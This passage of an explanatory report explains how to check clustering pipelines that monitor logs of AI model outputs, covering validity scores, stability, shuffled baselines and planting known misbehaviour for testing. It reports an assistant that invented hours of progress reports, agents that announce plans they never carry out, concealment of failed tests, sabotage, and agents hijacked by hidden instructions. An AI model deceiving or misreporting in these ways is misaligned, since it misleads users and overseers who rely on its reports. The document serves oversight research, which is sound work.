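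A more modest option is to let judges report behaviour that fits none of their categories. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends an "other" category with a written explanation. Transluce, which develops the transcript-analysis tool Docent, has users first ask an AI agent open questions about their runs, then write precise instructions for a judge that counts each behaviour. Both approaches still depend on a language model to flag unusual behaviour.

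OpenAI has used people's reactions as a signal instead. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes judges that look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, then check whether the assistant did something wrong. Clustering groups their findings into themes. In one case, the assistant had promised to work in the background and invented progress reports for hours. The assistant was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for model behaviour in conversations where the user's mood worsened. If the same ratio held for the 50 bad outputs in a million, the number of outputs to read would fall from 60,000 to about 30,000. The signal is also weakest for successful deception, because a user who believes a false report has no reason to be upset.

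*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) automates a method from the social sciences that builds categories from the data. One language-model agent labels what happens in each run and quotes the evidence, another groups the labels from a batch of runs into categories, and a third merges these into a running list. The process stops when two rounds in a row add very few new categories. On three collections for which experts had listed types of failure, the categories covered 74% to 91% of the experts' types, as judged by GPT-5. They also included failures missing from the experts' lists, such as announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out.

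The stopping rule suits common behaviour better than rare behaviour. A behaviour that occurs in one run out of 20,000 has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 2,000 runs, the size of the largest collections Lu and colleagues used. The list would stop growing whether or not the behaviour existed. The third agent also tends to merge a new category into an existing one when the two seem compatible, so a rare behaviour that appears may end up under the name of a more common one.

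## How can one tell whether the groups are real?

No single check can establish that groups are real, but several together can catch the most common mistakes. K-means returns k groups from any data, even if the data contain none. In *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space*, Pinto, Marques and Lopez (2026) ran k-means on 2,000 random points that had six coordinates each and no groups. It produced ten groups with different average profiles, and nothing in a plot of those profiles showed that the groups were artificial.

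A group can be real in two senses. There may be a gap between its members and other outputs, or its members may share a behaviour that a reviewer cares about. Either can be true without the other, and most standard checks test only for the gap.

### Scores based on distances alone

Analysts often check groups with the silhouette score, which Bergam and colleagues used to judge t-SNE maps. Suppose a text is at distances 0.6 and 0.8 from the two other members of its group, so the average, a, is 0.7. Its average distance to the texts in the nearest other group, b, is 1.0. Its silhouette is then

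(b − a) / the larger of a and b = (1.0 − 0.7) / 1.0 = 0.3

A score near 1 means the text clearly belongs to its group, and a negative score means another group is closer. The score for a whole grouping is the average over all texts. A common rule of thumb is that an average above 0.5 is reasonable and one above 0.7 is strong.

Distance concentration makes such thresholds unreliable. In the earlier example of two groups in 10,000 dimensions, typical distances were 141.4 within groups and 146.6 between them. The silhouette is therefore only about 0.035, although k-means can separate the groups almost perfectly. Pinto and colleagues' random points scored 0.12 to 0.135, so real groups can score far lower than clusters found in random data.

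Powell (2022), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*, argues that low values matter less than they seem to, because analysts often use these scores to choose the number of groups, and the correct number only has to score better than its neighbours. In simulations with five groups and 5 to 350 dimensions, all but one of 24 scores stayed as good or got better at picking out the correct number as dimensions were added. But each added dimension moved Powell's groups further apart. With many dimensions, texts in different groups would be nearly six times as far apart as texts in the same group, which is a much easier case than the one above. Noise did more damage than added dimensions, and every score's accuracy fell to about 20% or less when Powell added random points equal to 10% of the data.

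Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025) tested 26 scores on 16,177 synthetic datasets in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*. The silhouette picked the best available grouping in 57.2% of cases, more often than any other score. They excluded cases in which no grouping came close to the true one, so the result doesn't show whether the silhouette can detect when there are no groups.

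The average silhouette also hides small groups. In a collection of 100,000 outputs, a group of 100 has only 0.1% of the weight in the average. *Are Cluster Validity Measures (In)valid?* (2022) describes a version that averages within each group first, which would give every group equal weight. However, *When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (2025), a study of network data, warns that a small, valid group close to a large one can still get a low or negative score. A team that discards low-scoring groups could therefore discard outputs that show the misbehaviour it is looking for.

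### Agreement with known labels

If an analyst has labels for some texts, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how well the groups match them. It counts pairs of texts:

ARI = (S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E), where E = A × B / N

N is the number of pairs in the collection, of which A share a group, B share a label, and S share both. E is the value of S expected by chance, so a grouping no better than chance scores about 0.

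Suppose the earlier example of two tasks and two behaviours has 1,000 reports, with 250 for each combination. If k-means separates the two tasks perfectly, its ARI against task labels is 1. Against behaviour labels, A and B are both 249,500, N is 499,500 and S is 124,500. E is then about 124,625, so the ARI is −0.001, which means the grouping is useless for distinguishing the behaviours.

Even labels that include the misbehaviour may not help if it is rare. Suppose 100,000 outputs fall into 100 topics of 1,000, and 100 outputs within one topic are labelled separately as sabotage. A grouping that finds all the topics but doesn't separate the sabotage from its topic has an ARI of 0.999.

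How closely two groupings appear to agree also depends on the measure used. *ISBC* compared k-means groups of 127,600 text embeddings with groups of texts that had identical codes. The ARI was 0.04 to 0.09, but adjusted mutual information, which measures how much knowing one grouping helps predict the other, was about 0.40.

### What text-clustering benchmarks predict

Published scores for embedding models mostly come from MTEB, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. It groups texts with k-means and scores the groups by V-measure, as *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) explains. The V-measure combines two quantities:

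homogeneity = 1 − H(C|K) / H(C)

completeness = 1 − H(K|C) / H(K)

V = 2 × homogeneity × completeness / (homogeneity + completeness)

H(C) is the uncertainty about a text's category, and H(C|K) is the uncertainty that remains once its group is known. H(K) and H(K|C) are defined the same way, with groups and categories swapped.

*HUME* (El Assadi, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 embedding models with people on small samples from MTEB. On four English clustering datasets, the models' average scores ranged from 45.6 to 85.1 out of 100, and people averaged 67.4. On scientific papers, the best model scored 84.6 and people scored 49.2. However, two people who sorted the same 30 papers agreed no better than chance (ARI −0.001). El Assadi and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce labelling patterns in a task that has no single correct answer.

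The V-measure may also have inflated the models' scores, because it doesn't correct for chance. If 30 papers belong to ten categories of three, putting every paper in a group of its own scores 81 out of 100. This favors a model that has to produce many groups over a person who sorts the papers into a few broad ones.

Scores are lower on specialised text. *Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (2026) tested 22 models on patents. The highest V-measure was 0.534 and the highest ARI was 0.348, but they came from different models, so a team's choice of embedding model could depend on which measure it uses.

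These results predict little about how well an embedding model will work for monitoring. According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026), the clustering datasets consist of scientific papers, forum posts and similar texts. They test whether a model groups documents by subject, as Anthropic's synthetic test of Clio did. An embedding that separated honest from dishonest reports and ignored their subject would do badly on all of these tests. The patent test also gave k-means the correct number of groups, which nobody knows for a log. A very low score is a reason to avoid a model, but a high score doesn't show that the model can separate behaviours.

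### Stability

A team can check stability without labels by clustering the same embeddings with 20 different seeds and averaging the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between runs. A stricter version clusters random 80% samples of the collection and compares how each run groups the outputs that two samples share.

Pinto and colleagues' random points had an average ARI of only 0.33 between runs, which would rightly make an analyst suspicious. But when they used a single elongated cloud of points, k-means cut it in half the same way every time, with an ARI of 1.00. Survey answers from 8,360 students gave an ARI of 0.999. The two groups were students with generally low and generally high scores on six scales, most of which measured anxiety. Model outputs may also vary gradually, for example from short to long, and k-means could cut that range in the same place every time. A high ARI is therefore only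 weak evidence that groups are real, though a low one is still evidence against them.

The overall ARI can be high even when one group is unstable, so a team should also check any group it plans to act on. Suppose a suspicious group has 60 outputs, and the closest group in a second run has 75, including 45 of the same outputs. Together the two groups contain 90 distinct outputs, so their Jaccard similarity is 45/90, or 0.5. Only the 45 shared outputs are reliably grouped together, so a claim about all 60 would be premature.

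Sampling can itself make small groups disappear. If HDBSCAN's minimum group size is 10, a group of 12 outputs has a 44% chance of falling below that minimum in an 80% sample. Lowering the minimum to 8 for the samples reduces this problem.

### Data without groups

Another check is to run the whole pipeline on data that have no groups and see what score it gets. One way to create such data is to shuffle each coordinate separately across the texts, as in the earlier check on relative variance. After N repetitions, the analyst calculates

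p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real data) / (N + 1)

If none of 99 shuffled runs scores as high, p is 0.01.

*ASTRA* (2026), which clusters descriptions of art and technology institutions, shows why comparing with shuffled data is useful. Its groups had a silhouette score of 0.64, which looks good by the usual rule of thumb, but three kinds of shuffled data averaged between 0.56 and 0.59. The difference was too consistent to be chance, but it was small, so most of the 0.64 could be reached without the real structure.

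Whether groups look better than chance can depend on the random data they are compared with. *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026) applied UMAP and HDBSCAN to records of knotted cords from the Inka empire. In the original 27 coordinates, the groups had a silhouette of 0.062, worse than the average of 0.259 for shuffled data, but they seemed better than chance when compared with normally distributed random data. The paper's explanation is that the real data has many zeros, which shuffling keeps and a normal distribution doesn't reproduce. Sparse text vectors also have many zeros, so shuffled data is the safer reference for them.

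But shuffling also removes the correlations that make a cloud elongated. Pinto and colleagues' elongated cloud had no groups, yet its silhouette was 0.26, compared with 0.115 for a cloud with independent coordinates, so it would probably score higher than its shuffled version. For dense embeddings, an analyst can add a second reference drawn from a normal distribution with the same correlations as the real data.

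An October re-analysis of khipus with the same main title, *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus* (2026), found that the same code and data can give different results on different computers. On one machine, the silhouette was 0.474, and about 6% of reference datasets scored as well. On another machine with slightly different software versions, the silhouette was 0.527, and none of 30 reference datasets matched it. Teams should therefore repeat important analyses on a second machine.

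Groups that follow topic can pass all of these reference tests, so the tests don't show whether clustering finds misbehaviour.

### Planting a known behaviour

The most direct test for monitoring is to hide a known behaviour in a collection and see whether a reviewer finds it. For 100,000 outputs and a reading budget of 500, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as concealing a failed test, and write down what counts as finding it.
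2. Have a model produce examples on the same kinds of task as the log, in varied wording. Have the same model produce an equal number of honest outputs.
3. Add 1,000, 100 or 10 of the bad outputs and as many of the honest ones, and remove ordinary outputs to keep the total at 100,000.
4. Run the pipeline with settings fixed in advance.
5. Give the groups to a reviewer who doesn't know what the team planted, or whether it planted anything. The reviewer stops after 500 outputs.
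6. Have a second reviewer read 500 outputs at random from the same collection.
7. Repeat with new samples and other behaviours, including some collections with nothing planted, to measure false alarms.

The table shows what random reading would achieve if the reviewer recognised every bad output.

| Rate | Planted bad outputs | Chance that 500 random outputs include one | Random outputs to read for a 95% chance |
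|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 99% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 39% | 2,950 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 5% | 25,900 |

At 1%, clustering can hardly improve on random reading, so the test is informative mainly at the two lower rates. Suppose the pipeline makes 100 groups of about 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer reads five from each. If all 100 bad outputs are in one group, the reviewer has a 41% chance of seeing at least one, barely better than random reading. If they are in a group of only 125 outputs, the chance is over 99%.

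Planted outputs can be too easy to find. In *AgentDrift* (2026), a collection of synthetic runs in which hidden instructions are meant to hijack an agent, 28.9% of the planted texts named the same invented web domain. A clustering method could group these texts by the domain and appear to have found the attack. The honest outputs in step 2 guard against a similar mistake. If the reviewer's suspicious group contains as many honest outputs from the same model as bad ones, the pipeline has probably grouped the outputs by the model's style.

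The ordinary outputs should also include harmless lookalikes, such as agents that delete logs because a user asked them to. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when attacks made up 2% of runs, 11.7% of one detector's alerts were correct if all other runs were ordinary harmless ones, but only 3.9% if they were all difficult lookalikes. With a mixture of the two, this share fell from 7.6% to 0.4% when attacks dropped from 2% to 0.1% of runs. The detector's AUROC of 0.879 gave little indication that so few of its alerts would be correct.

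Repeating the test twenty times at each of the three rates requires 30,000 readings for a single behaviour, not counting the random comparison. Even then, finding the behaviour in 12 of 20 repetitions would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 36% to 81%. A program can record the rank of the first planted output in every repetition, as Zhong and colleagues did for known exploits, so that people review a smaller number of trials. The human trials are still necessary because a reviewer may read a bad output without recognising it.

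No published study appears to have run the full test on model outputs at 0.01%. The planted-pattern test by Jiang, Sun and colleagues went no lower than 0.1%. A pipeline that finds planted behaviours may still miss unforeseen ones. The test is more informative if it uses several very different behaviours and some of them are kept secret from the people who tune the pipeline.

### When the data change

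A grouping that works in March may be misleading by June, because developers release new models and users find new tasks. If the team keeps the old k-means centres, a group labelled "refusals" may gradually fill with outputs of another kind. To detect this, the team can record in March the distance from each centre within which 99% of the group's outputs fall. If 10% of the outputs assigned to the group in June are further away than that, the label probably no longer fits. Rare behaviour is harder to notice this way, since fifty unusual outputs in a group of 5,000 would raise the share beyond the limit only from 1% to about 2%.

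*Grading the Graders* (2026) describes a monitor for unusual language model responses that did badly when its inputs differed from those used to set it up. It had an AUC of 0.82 on held-out data, but with more realistic variety in the inputs, it wrongly flagged 92% of normal responses. Comparing each response only with earlier responses to the same test prompt reduced that rate to 30%. The inputs changed in variety rather than over time, but new uses of a model could cause the same problem.

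Fitting new groups fixes outdated labels but makes it harder to compare periods. For example, a new grouping might put 2.0% of March outputs and 2.4% of June outputs among refusals, which is an increase. If the old grouping put 3.0% of March outputs there, comparing that figure with the new one for June would wrongly suggest a decrease. A team should therefore apply the new grouping to both periods, and fit it with several seeds to see how much the percentages vary by chance.

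Changing the embedding model requires more work, because vectors from different models aren't comparable. The team has to embed the older texts again, which is impossible if it has deleted them to protect users' privacy.
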